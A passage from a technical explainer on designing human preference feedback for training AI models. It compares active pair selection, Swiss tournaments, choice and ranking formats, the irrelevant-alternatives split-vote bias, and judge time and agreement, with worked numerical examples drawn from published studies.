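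Their remedy is to maximise information gain, which separates two reasons for being unsure:

information gain = the system's uncertainty about the answer − the judge's own uncertainty when she gives it

Suppose the software gives equal odds to the manager liking formal or chatty notices. If it shows her one of each, its uncertainty about which she will pick is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she has a firm preference, her own uncertainty is zero and the gain is a full bit. If she picks her favourite style only 88% of the time, her uncertainty is 0.53 bits and the gain falls to 0.47. With two identical notices, both uncertainties are one bit and the gain is zero. The method therefore favours questions that the software cannot predict but the manager can easily answer. It also gives a rule for when to stop, which is when the best remaining question is worth less than the effort of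 answering it.

Judges can also be allowed to answer "about equal". In Bıyık and colleagues' version, people reliably notice a difference only when one candidate leads by some minimum margin. With the margin they chose, a judge comparing two equally good candidates answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each one 27% of the time. If one candidate leads by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the judge answers "about equal" 22% of the time, picks the better candidate 73% of the time and picks the worse one 5% of the time. In simulations the extra answer reduced mistakes, and it stopped the older method from treating identical pairs as ideal.

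The tests with people did not offer "about equal" as an answer. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and object-tossing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the driving and tossing tasks they said less often that they could not tell the options apart. In those two tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the system had learned from the information-gain questions. These results show that choosing questions by information gain is better than the other method, but the tests did not compare either method with random pairs.

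### Pair selection for language models

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method first finds the prompts on which the policy's responses are most unpredictable. From those, it selects the pairs where the policy's implied preference is strongest, which p(1 − p) would rank last. The method aims to find pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, because correcting those errors changes the policy the most.

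The better approach depends on how reliable the predictions are. If they are reliable, judging a pair with a p of 0.95 wastes the judge's time. Early in training they are often unreliable, so even confident predictions are worth checking. In experiments on models with about one billion parameters, Muldrew and colleagues found that their selection method raised win rates by an average of 1% to 6% over random selection. GPT-4 made all the judgements because paying people to repeat them for every experiment was impractical.

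Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, come closer to a test with human judges. They wanted to learn which of several language models is best for each type of prompt, so each judgement compared responses from two models. They replayed recorded votes as though collecting them live, and chose pairs adaptively, according to how much each would reduce the uncertainty in their estimates. One source of votes was MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which people had cast somewhat more than half of the votes and GPT-4 the rest. There, they could predict preferences with nearly 80% accuracy from 100 adaptively chosen votes, but little better than guessing from 100 votes on random pairs. Adaptive choice also helped substantially on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena.

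The advantage disappeared with five newer and more evenly matched models. After 300 votes, predictions of preferences were not much better than chance with either adaptive or random selection. Roy and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs adaptively helps little when no model is clearly better for a given type of prompt. In their simulations, several older selection rules sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

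Choi and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they added a rule to LiRE that favours clips on which several reward models disagree. The rule improved results in two tasks and worsened them in a third, and they suspect that it selected too many clips that were hard to tell apart.

### Swiss tournaments

A Swiss tournament, a format from chess, is a practical way to choose pairs when the candidates already exist and someone needs to rank them all. The first round pairs them at random, and each later round pairs candidates with similar records. With eight drafts, three rounds take 12 comparisons, while a knockout takes seven and comparing every possible pair takes 28. Unlike in a knockout, no candidate drops out, so a good draft that loses an early comparison by mistake can still recover.

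Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated several ways of ranking 100 items and measured how closely the estimated scores matched the true ones. Their best method combined Swiss rounds with the p(1 − p) rule and used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Choosing pairs at random and scoring them with the Bradley–Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to do better. One hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so most of the random comparisons were repeats.

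The program simulated all the judges. It gave each item a fixed hidden value and drew the answers from a formula based on the differences between those values, with occasional ties. The simulated judges never tired, changed their minds or had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), though human judges may do all three. The sevenfold saving shows what good pairing can achieve when judges behave as the model assumes.

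Developers already use Swiss tournaments with AI judges. In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rank 150 mathematics problems by their relevance to a given problem, and repeated this for 1,000 given problems. Each ranking took 1,500 pairwise comparisons over twenty Swiss rounds, whereas judging every pair would have taken 11,175. The team checked the model's judgements against human annotations.

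### Preferences that go in circles

All these methods have a problem if the manager's preferences form a cycle. She might prefer B to A for its detail, C to B for its tone, and A to C because it is shorter. If she keeps the winner of each comparison, the last draft she sees wins, whatever the order.

*Optimizing with comparisons* defines the best output even when the judge's preferences are circular. Christiano treats comparison as a game in which two players each choose an output, and the player whose output the judge prefers wins. If one output beats all the others, both players should choose it. If the preferences are circular, the solution is a mixture in which each output is played at a certain frequency, chosen so that no rival output beats the mixture more than half the time. Game theorists call this solution the minimax equilibrium.

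Suppose the manager prefers B to A 90% of the time, C to B 60% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium is to choose C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. Against A, for instance, B wins often enough to make up for C's losses.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a different result. Its scores cannot represent a circle of preferences, so fitting the model finds the consistent scores that come closest to matching the comparisons. When each pair is compared equally often, the draft with the most wins gets the highest score. That is B, because it beats A by a large margin, although the manager prefers C to B 60% of the time.

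Christiano argues that the equilibrium is good enough for most of the uses he has in mind. No rival reliably outperforms any draft in the mixture, because the rival always does worse than that draft against some third one. For example, C loses to A, but C beats B 60% of the time and A beats B only 10% of the time. The equilibrium also handles near-copies, which distort the Plackett–Luce formula. If the policy adds a copy of B with one comma moved, the two share B's frequency of one sixth, and the other frequencies stay the same.

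However, the mixture is an odd rule for choosing which notice to send. One notice in six would be A, even though the manager nearly always prefers B. Mixing makes sense in a game because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice, but the tenants are not trying to beat her notice with another one. She would probably do better to decide whether detail, tone or length matters most for this message.

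A more serious problem arises when the answers come from many people and record only which option won. Suppose 60% of tenants find one notice slightly tidier than any other, and the remaining 40% cannot understand it. That notice wins every comparison by majority vote, so the equilibrium is to send it every time. Christiano accepts that such answers discard the strength of preferences but still considers the result fine for most of his purposes. That seems reasonable when one person is choosing between options they value almost equally, but not when a minority has much more at stake. His method also lets judges say how much better one option is, which would help if different judges' answers were comparable.

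Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium, and Christiano claims only that his procedures will find it if they converge. If B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, a system that always moved towards whatever beat its latest output would keep cycling through the three.

### Rounds, waiting and early answers

A developer can prepare random pairs in advance and give them to any number of judges at once, but can't choose adaptive questions until earlier answers are in. If every question depended on the previous answer, 2,500 comparisons at a minute each would take almost 42 hours, however many judges were available.

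Running the comparisons in rounds reduces the delay. A Swiss tournament of 100 items allows 50 comparisons at once, so 2,500 comparisons need at least 50 rounds. With 50 judges, each round lasts until the slowest judge answers. If that takes three minutes, the tournament takes two and a half hours, and the judges spend much of it waiting. The 17,500 random comparisons would keep the same judges busy for nearly six hours at a minute each, so the tournament would still finish sooner if the simulated reduction in comparisons held for human judges. It might not if the reduction were smaller or the judges were slower.

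The software also takes time to choose questions. In one experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot took about 45 seconds to work out each question. Participants waited about 11 minutes in total over 15 questions, and several complained. The researchers later had the program choose from 500,000 questions prepared in advance. Bıyık also describes methods that select questions in batches, which saves time but means that an answer can't influence the choice of other questions in the same batch.

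Adaptive methods depend heavily on their early answers, because those decide what the judge sees later. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos note that the order of comparisons affects the final ratings in Elo, the chess rating system that most of their tournaments used. They tried starting with random rounds, which a developer could prepare in advance, and switching to Swiss pairing halfway through. With few comparisons, this did worse than random pairs scored with the Bradley–Terry model. Only the tournaments that adapted from the start consistently did better than the random pairs.

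## How much a single answer reveals

The number of possible answers to a question limits how much one answer can reveal, however well a developer chooses the question. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so each answer carries at most one bit. A choice among n candidates carries at most log₂ n bits. A ranking of all n has n! possible answers (1 × 2 × … × n) and carries at most log₂(n!) bits.

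| n | Choice: bits per answer | Choice: bits per output read | Ranking: bits per answer | Ranking: bits per output read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.58 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 15.30 | 1.91 |

When n doubles, the judge reads twice as many outputs, but choosing the best one gives only one more bit of information. A choice therefore gives the most information per output read when there are three candidates, though only by a small margin. With eight, it gives less per output than a pairwise comparison. A ranking gives more per output as n grows, because it places every candidate.

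An answer reaches these ceilings only if the developer could not predict it at all and the judge makes no mistakes. The manager's three successive comparisons of drafts A to D could in principle carry three bits, but they carry 2.73 even if she makes no mistakes. Her first answer carries a full bit. After that, her answers are partly predictable, because the current winner has a two-thirds chance of winning the second comparison and a three-quarters chance of winning the third. Two of the 2.73 bits identify the best draft, which is all a single choice among the four would reveal. The other 0.73 bits concern the order of the losing drafts.

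### What noise takes away

The manager's mistakes reduce the information in her answers far more than predictability does. Suppose one of two drafts leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and each is equally likely to be the leader. The manager picks the better draft 73% of the time, so even someone who knew the scores would have 0.84 bits of uncertainty about her answer. By the information-gain formula, her answer reveals only 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits about which draft is better, so it would take more than six such answers to supply one bit. If the lead is 0.1, she is right 52.5% of the time and each answer reveals about 0.002 bits.

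With answers this noisy, Fisher information is a better guide than the ceilings to how the formats compare. It measures how precisely the hidden scores can be estimated from an answer, and doubling it halves the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) gives its form under the Plackett–Luce model. If the judge picks candidate i with probability pᵢ and candidate j with probability pⱼ, one choice supplies pᵢ × pⱼ of information about the difference between their scores. For a pairwise comparison this is p(1 − p), the quantity some developers use to decide which pair to show.

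An exchange rate between the formats follows if all the candidates are equally good:

one pairwise comparison: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, about one pair

one choice among n: 1/n × 1/n = 1/n², about each of n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or (n − 1)/(2n) in total

one choice ÷ one comparison = 2(n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of four candidates gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons spread evenly over the same four. However large the set, a single choice never gives more information than two such comparisons.

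Since Plackett–Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, adding up their values gives

one ranking ÷ one comparison = 2(n − Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For four candidates this is 1.5 + 1.33 + 1, or about 3.8.

| n | Value of a choice, in comparisons | Value of a ranking, in comparisons | Pairs that the ranking implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
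| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 36 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 25.2 | 120 |

When the candidates are equally good, choosing the best of n gives less information per output read than a pairwise comparison for every n above 2. With four candidates, each output read provides as much information as 0.38 of a pairwise comparison, against 0.5 with a pair.

### Why 36 pairs are worth only 12

An equivalent description of the Plackett–Luce model explains the gap between the last two columns. For each question, the judge forms one impression of every candidate, equal to its hidden score plus a random error, and orders the candidates by those impressions. If she underrates a draft while ranking nine, the same error counts against it in all eight of its implied pairs. If she compared the 36 pairs separately, she would form a new impression of each draft eight times, and the errors would partly cancel.

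Hajek and colleagues also consider an analyst who could see the impressions themselves. Seeing them for nine equally good candidates would give as much information as 16 comparisons, so no method of processing a ranking could extract 36 comparisons' worth. A ranking of nine contains at most four pairs that share no candidate and are therefore independent.

Their simulations generated rankings of 1,024 equally good items and cut them into shorter ones, down to pairs, while keeping the total number of items ranked the same. With plenty of data, the squared error in the estimated scores was about four times as large with pairs as with full rankings. The formula predicts this ratio, because a very long ranking is worth nearly two comparisons per item and a pair is worth half a comparison per item. When the items differed so much that the best would beat the worst 98% of the time, the ratio was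 about six.

At these exchange rates, the data of Ouyang and colleagues would be worth roughly 130,000 to 410,000 evenly spread comparisons if each of their 33,000 prompts received one ranking of four to nine responses. The rankings themselves imply 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 choices among four texts for each style task, which would be worth 7,500 evenly spread comparisons.

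These conversions assume that the candidates are equally good, that there are many answers, that judges are at least as careful with nine candidates as with two, and that the pairwise comparisons cover all pairs evenly. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the best achievable error depends on which pairs the judges compare. If judges compare A only with B and C only with D, no number of answers will show whether A is better than C. Shah and colleagues also found that the error shrinks at the same rate, apart from a constant factor, with pairwise answers as with direct numerical measurements of each item.

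### When the judge never errs

At the other extreme, the candidates differ so clearly that the judge always orders them correctly. Her choice among n candidates then identifies the best one, which would otherwise take n − 1 comparisons. A choice among four is therefore worth three comparisons, up from 1.5 when the candidates are equal, and a choice among sixteen is worth 15, up from 1.9. Rankings gain less. Software that chooses each pair well can sort four candidates with at most five error-free comparisons and nine with at most 19, so a ranking of nine is worth 19 comparisons, up from 12.3 when the candidates are equal.

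Real judgements usually fall between these cases. If one of four drafts leads the other three by 1, and the software has no information about which, a manager choosing among all four picks the leading draft 48% of the time. Her answer reveals 0.17 bits about which draft it is, compared with 0.08 bits if she compares two of the four at random. The choice among four thus reveals about 2.1 times as much as a random comparison. With a lead of 2, it reveals 2.9 times as much. This ratio approaches 4 as the lead grows, but only because half of all random pairs leave out the best draft. With a very large lead, three comparisons would be enough to find the best draft if the winner of each were compared with the next draft.

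So the value of a large set depends on how much the candidates differ relative to the judge's errors. For sixteen competent, similar drafts from one policy, that value will be close to the lower figure.

### How many answers it takes to find the best

A developer who wants one good output does not need to know every score. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, asked how many questions it takes to find a near-best candidate in a large pool if each question shows n candidates and the judge names the winner. They count a candidate as near-best if it would beat the true best more than 1/2 − ε of the time, and they allow the search to fail with probability δ. In the worst case, the number of judgements m must be at least of the order of

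(pool size / ε²) × ln(1/δ)

Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of answers required, but the order of that number does not depend on n. Showing sixteen candidates at a time requires the same order of answers as showing two, and the judge has to read eight times as many outputs per answer.

Saha and Gopalan explain this by competition. A larger set tests more candidates at once but makes it harder for a good one to win. Suppose the best of sixteen drafts would beat any of the others 60% of the time, and the others are equally good. In 1,000 choices among all sixteen, it wins about 91 times and each of the others wins about 61 times. In 1,000 pairwise comparisons spread evenly over the drafts, it appears 125 times and wins 75. The judge sees the best draft eight times as often when choosing among all sixteen, but picks it only about 1.2 times as often.

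The same cancellation occurs in one of the paper's algorithms, which keeps a current favourite and shows it repeatedly alongside n − 1 other candidates until there are enough answers to tell whether one of them is better. A larger n means fewer groups, but each group needs proportionally more questions because each candidate wins less often.

If the judge ranks the top k of the n candidates instead of only naming the winner, the lower bound falls by a factor of k. Saha and Gopalan designed algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of this reduced bound. They explain informally that a winner provides about log n bits of information, while a ranking of the top k provides about k times as many. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), they found the same pattern for ordering the whole pool. Learning only the winners of larger sets brought essentially no improvement over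 pairs, while top-k rankings brought a k-fold improvement.

In *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018) studied how many answers a judge who names only winners must give to identify a group of the best candidates, such as the top ten, or to rank the whole pool. They assumed that even the weakest candidate has some chance of beating the strongest. Their lower bounds do not depend on n for either task, so larger sets can reduce the number of answers by a constant factor at most. Larger sets did need fewer answers in their simulations, which is consistent with the bounds because results about the order of growth ignore constant factors. An exchange rate of nearly two is one such factor, and it would matter to a developer paying for 10,000 answers.

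Developers who train language models also need to predict judgements on prompts that nobody has judged. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that full rankings help here too, if scores depend linearly on known features of the outputs. For a given number of rankings, the main term in their error bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs in each ranking, so it is half as large for rankings of eight as for pairs. Earlier bounds did not improve with n and sometimes got worse, apparently more because of how they were derived than because of the data. In tests on two question-and-answer datasets, the error fell as rankings grew from two outputs to seven, although a reward model rather than people supplied all the rankings.

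### Easy and hard pools

Worst-case results describe pools in which the candidates are hard to tell apart. Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, worked out how many answers each pool requires, up to logarithmic factors. Their formula is a sum of several terms, only one of which depends on n. That term is the pool size divided by n, which is the number of questions needed to show every candidate once. The other terms depend mainly on how close the candidates' scores are. A larger n makes a big difference only when those other terms are small, which is when the search is already easy.

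Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that larger sets reduce the number of answers needed most when the best candidate is far ahead of the others. They give the best candidate a weight of 1 and every other candidate a weight equal to its odds against the best. Their bound on the number of answers is proportional to the average weight of the n strongest candidates, where n is the size of the set. If the others all have a weight of 0.01, so that the best beats any of them 99% of the time, this average is 0.51 for pairs and 0.07 for sets of sixteen, which makes the bound about seven times smaller. If the others have a weight of 0.99, the average is about 0.99 in both cases, and larger sets barely reduce the bound. Top-k rankings reduce the number of answers by a further factor of k.

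A large set therefore works well for the property manager when only one of sixteen drafts includes the right date, but poorly when all sixteen are accurate and differ only slightly in wording.

### When a third candidate changes the odds

Plackett–Luce assumes that a third candidate never alters the odds between two others, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) extends the analysis of how many answers are needed to a wider family of models that need not have this property. But those models still assume that each candidate's random error is independent of the others. Near-duplicates violate that assumption too, because a judge who dislikes one chatty draft today will also dislike its copy.

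*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the independence assumption (IIA) can reverse what a developer concludes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) data. Suppose that 60% of property managers prefer formal notices and 40% prefer chatty ones. Each manager sees two nearly identical formal drafts and one chatty draft. The managers who prefer formal notices split evenly between the two formal drafts, so each formal draft gets 30% of the choices and the chatty draft gets 40%. A developer who fits Plackett–Luce scores to these choices will give the chatty draft the highest score and predict that it beats a formal draft 40/(30 + 40) = 57% of the time, when it would actually win 40% of the time. Collecting more answers of this kind would make the developer more confident without correcting the error.

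This becomes more likely when the policy already writes what most people want, because the popular style then crowds the sets and splits its own vote. Xu and colleagues analysed a case with two styles, where judges don't care which draft they get within their preferred style. If a share z of the policy's drafts are in the popular style, training turns the policy against that style whenever the share of people who prefer it is below

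(z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

When people choose between pairs of drafts, training favours whichever style more than half of them prefer. With larger sets, if 80% of the drafts are formal, the share of people who must prefer formal drafts for training to favour them is 60% for sets of three, 66% for sets of four and 76% for sets of eight. In simulations where 60% of people preferred the style that made up 80% of the drafts, training on pairs consistently produced that style, but training on larger sets consistently produced the less popular one.

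Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models on responses to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The language model GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. A simulated judge, also GPT-4, preferred the informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, predicted the judge's preference in about 70% of test pairs. A reward model trained on 800 choices among four responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, was right less than half the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the notices: the three informative responses split 70% of the choices and get about 23% each, while the short response gets 30%. The results come from one prompt and deliberately lopsided sets, so they show that the failure can happen in practice but not how often it does.

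A developer can reduce the bias by removing near-duplicates before the judge sees them. This would also give the judge less to read with little loss of information, because a choice among two interchangeable formal drafts and a chatty one reveals little more than a choice between one formal draft and the chatty one. Asking a model to write all the candidates together and make them differ, as Zhang and colleagues did, should also help, because fewer of them would be near-duplicates.

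Rankings are less vulnerable. Suppose each manager ranks the three notices, putting the style they prefer first and ordering the two formal drafts at random. A developer's estimate of the share of people who prefer formal notices then depends on both the question asked and the method used to fit the answers.

| Question | Method of fitting | Inferred share preferring formal |
|---|---|---|
| One formal draft against one chatty draft | Bradley–Terry | 60% (correct) |
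| Best of three, two of them formal | Plackett–Luce | 43% |
| Ranking of the same three | Plackett–Luce | 67% |
| Ranking of the same three | Split into pairs, then Bradley–Terry | 60% (correct) |

Fitting the whole ranking exaggerates the majority but gets the direction right. Splitting the ranking into pairs removes the error, because each formal draft ranks above the chatty one for exactly 60% of managers. Splitting a best-of-three choice into pairs does not help, because when a manager picks one formal draft, the data don't record that the other one also beats the chatty draft.

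Developers often split richer answers into pairs anyway. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) notes that many academic studies go further and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains robots on rankings from a vision-language model, points out that splitting a ranking keeps the data but discards its joint structure. Discarding that structure can help when near-duplicates distort it. Lee and colleagues also found that splitting took less computation than fitting the whole ranking and gave smaller errors in their experiments, even though their simulated judges followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

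Pairwise questions avoid the split vote, but a third option can still affect what a developer learns from them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested this with synthetic preferences. When the data covered only two options, standard training produced a policy that almost always chose the one the majority preferred. When the data included a third option, standard training switched almost entirely to the option that the majority had rejected. A method that aims for the maximal lottery, another name for the equilibrium in Christiano's comparison game, chose the majority's option in both cases.

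## What a judgement costs in time and error

When four drafts are equally good, choosing among them gives about as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons, but it takes the judge longer. Whether the extra time is worth it depends on how she spends it. She has to read the prompt, read each draft, remember the earlier drafts while reading the later ones, and decide. Times in this section are per answer unless otherwise stated.

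### Where the time goes

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports how long annotators took to compare pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document, such as a news article. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked boxes to explain why, a comparison took 455 seconds, only 36 more, although they marked about ten passages per pair.

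Highlighting took under four seconds per passage, so the annotators can't have been searching from scratch. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the plain comparison is already hard work, because annotators must read the question and both answers closely and weigh them up before choosing. The highlighting then mostly records what they have already noticed.

Comparisons of short material take seconds. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions described images, using ten ratings and ten comparisons. Rating one caption from 1 to 5 took 10.16 seconds on average, and choosing the better of two captions for the same image took 9.52. The comparison required about twice as much reading in slightly less time, so the decision was probably quicker. If reading a caption took 4 seconds, for example, people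 would have spent about 6 seconds deciding on a rating and 1.5 seconds deciding between two captions. However, only four of the eight people were faster at comparing, so the difference in total time could be chance. For paintings, which need no reading, Minni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10.

Similar candidates take longer to compare. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers took 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. The researchers may have spent some of the extra three minutes reading, if that model wrote longer answers than the weaker models did.

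Because these times vary so much, the number of comparisons alone is a poor guide to how long they take. *Artificial Hivemind* collected its pairwise preferences in sessions of 20. At the speeds above, such a session would take about three minutes with captions and well over two hours with long answers to difficult questions.

### The best number of candidates

If reading takes up most of the time, the best n depends on the length of the prompt. Let a be the time it takes to read the prompt divided by the time it takes to read one candidate. A question with n candidates then takes as long as reading a + n candidates. Since a choice among n equally good candidates is worth 2(n − 1)/n comparisons,

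information per unit of time = 2(n − 1) / (n(a + n))

Each extra candidate makes better use of the time spent on the prompt, but adds less information than the one before. Setting the derivative to zero gives n² − 2n − a = 0, and therefore

best n = 1 + √(1 + a)

| Time to read the prompt, in candidates (a) | Best n | Information per minute, compared with a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | the same |
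| 3 | 3 | 11% more |
| 8 | 4 | 25% more |
| 15 | 5 | 36% more |

The property manager knows what her notice has to cover, so reading the prompt takes her almost no time and she should compare two drafts at a time. The report takes ten minutes to read and each summary takes one, so a is 10 and the best number of summaries to compare is four. Choosing among four then gives 29% more information per minute than choosing between two.

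The formula assumes, among other things, that each question goes to someone who has not yet read the prompt. If one person answers three questions about the same report, each question accounts for only a third of the reading time, so *a* falls from 10 to 3.3 and the best *n* falls to three.

The formula also assumes that the candidates are equally good. If they differ so clearly that the judge never makes a mistake, a choice is worth n − 1 comparisons, and the information per minute keeps rising as n grows. The formula therefore gives a set size that is too small when one candidate stands out.

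A third assumption is that deciding takes no time. A fixed deciding time has the same effect as a longer prompt, so it favours larger sets. But if the judge has to keep going back to earlier candidates, each additional candidate takes longer than the last, which favours smaller sets.

Finally, the formula assumes that judges' errors are the same size however many candidates they see. The result is sensitive to this assumption because information falls with the square of the error size. When a is 8, a choice among four loses its 25% advantage if the judge's errors are 12% larger than with a pair. When a is 3, errors 5% larger cancel the advantage of showing three.

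### Whether larger sets cause more errors

In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged ten Japanese translations of each English document, nine by AI systems and one by a person. The study varied how many translations they saw at once, from one to four. The translators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100, rather than choosing a winner.

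| Translations shown | Seconds per translated paragraph | Total for all versions of the paragraph | Added by the last version | Average gap between two judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 77.8 | – | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 110.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 161.1 | 50.3 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 237.2 | 76.1 | 19.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which gave the shortest time per translation and the closest agreement between judges. When asked how many they could handle at once, three translators said three, two said two and one said four. For social media posts, however, showing two gave the shortest time per translation, and showing three was no faster than showing one.

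The time added by each version rises from 33 seconds to 50 and then 76, whereas in the set-size formula it is constant. A rise would be expected if people find it harder to keep track of several versions at once.

Showing three translations at once works well for scoring because each one gets its own score. A choice gives less information per candidate. If choosing took as long as the table shows for scoring, a choice among three would give 8% less information per minute than a choice between two, and a choice among four would give 30% less. These percentages are only a rough guide, because choosing should be quicker than marking every error.

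The experiment showed no steady increase in error as the number of candidates rose to four. When translators scored the same translation twice, their two scores differed least with four translations on the screen (8.4 points) and most with two (14.1). But a translator can score four texts one at a time, while someone choosing the best has to compare them all. To test the formula's assumption, researchers would have to ask people to choose among two, three, four or more language-model responses and then repeat some of the questions. There appears to be no controlled evidence of that kind.

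Survey researchers have used questions with several options for much longer, often as best–worst scaling, where people pick both the best and the worst item in a set. With four items, these two picks settle five of the six pairs. *Discrete choice experiments*, an introduction for communication researchers, describes this as less demanding than ranking the whole set. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* contrasts 50 best–worst questions with the 1,225 needed to compare every pair among 50 items. This contrast exaggerates the reduction in work, because scores can be estimated without comparing every pair, and each best–worst question involves more reading than a pairwise one.

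This research also identifies two sources of error. Chrzan and Peitz (2019), in *Best-Worst Scaling with many items*, warn that adding items to a survey can tire people and may lower the quality of their answers, though this concerns the length of the whole survey, not the size of each set. Campbell and Erdem (2014), in *Position bias in best-worst scaling surveys*, study people's tendency to favour certain positions in a list. Using a survey about whom British consumers trust on nanotechnology in food, they recommend estimating a separate effect for each position, so that a favoured position does not inflate an item's score. Neither finding shows how fast errors grow with n.

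### How consistent people are with pairs

People are often inconsistent even with two candidates. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare six answers to each question, two at a time. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from different models, and for 33.2% when they all came from the same model. Verdicts counted as conflicting if the students chose different answers or if only one of them called a tie.

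These percentages combine the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people. Feng and colleagues found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25.0% of the harder pairs. That rate isn't directly comparable with the students' 33.2%, because the model judged both orders itself, so its rate includes no disagreement between judges.

Circular preferences explain little of the students' inconsistency. Each question had 30 verdicts, with every pair judged once in each order. For the harder questions, an average of 6.5 verdicts had to change to produce a consistent ranking, at least 5.0 of them because the two verdicts on a pair conflicted. For the easier questions, such conflicts accounted for nearly all of the average 2.2 changes.

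*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own judgements. Ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, where only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every answer has the same chance of matching the person's usual preference, that chance is about 80%, because two answers would then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. This estimate ignores any switches to "about the same".

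Some disagreement between people comes from differences in taste rather than error. Two careful judges may prefer different responses when several are equally valid. *Artificial Hivemind* collected many people's opinions of each response to open-ended prompts, and found that people disagreed far more on some examples than on others. Asking the same person a question twice helps to separate taste from error, because a stable taste should produce the same answer both times.

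Order effects are easier to control. Like many studies, *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, randomly swapped the order of the two responses. Suppose the manager picks the draft on the left 55% of the time when two drafts are equally good. Random swapping keeps this habit from favouring either draft on average, but the habit still adds noise to each answer.

In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, a translation's position on the screen barely affected its score. A translation lost about half a point out of 100 on average when a stronger one appeared beside it. Random grouping should spread that effect fairly evenly across the systems.

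### Comparing agreement between formats

Researchers often judge reliability by the percentage of questions on which two people give the same answer. This percentage isn't directly comparable between questions with two and four candidates, because two people answering at random would agree half the time with two candidates but only a quarter of the time with four.

Judges will agree less often when choosing from larger sets, even if their errors are the same size. Suppose draft A leads three equally good drafts by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Under the Plackett–Luce model, two judges would agree 32% of the time when choosing the best of all four, and 55% of the time when comparing random pairs of them. Ziegler and colleagues used choices among four in 2019. A developer who switched from that format to pairs could see agreement rise without any improvement in the judges.

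A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they agree 60% of the time, kappa is 0.20 for pairs and 0.47 for choices among four. In the example with the leading draft, the two values are close, at 0.11 for pairs and 0.09 for choices among four.

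Agreement also depends on the material. In Minni and colleagues' study, average kappa was 0.78 for captions of the same image and 0.85 for captions of different images, which differed more in quality. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had a Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, of 0.47. The answers they compared were much longer than the captions, which may have made the comparisons harder. The answers also came from one model and may have been closer in quality.

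### An "about equal" option

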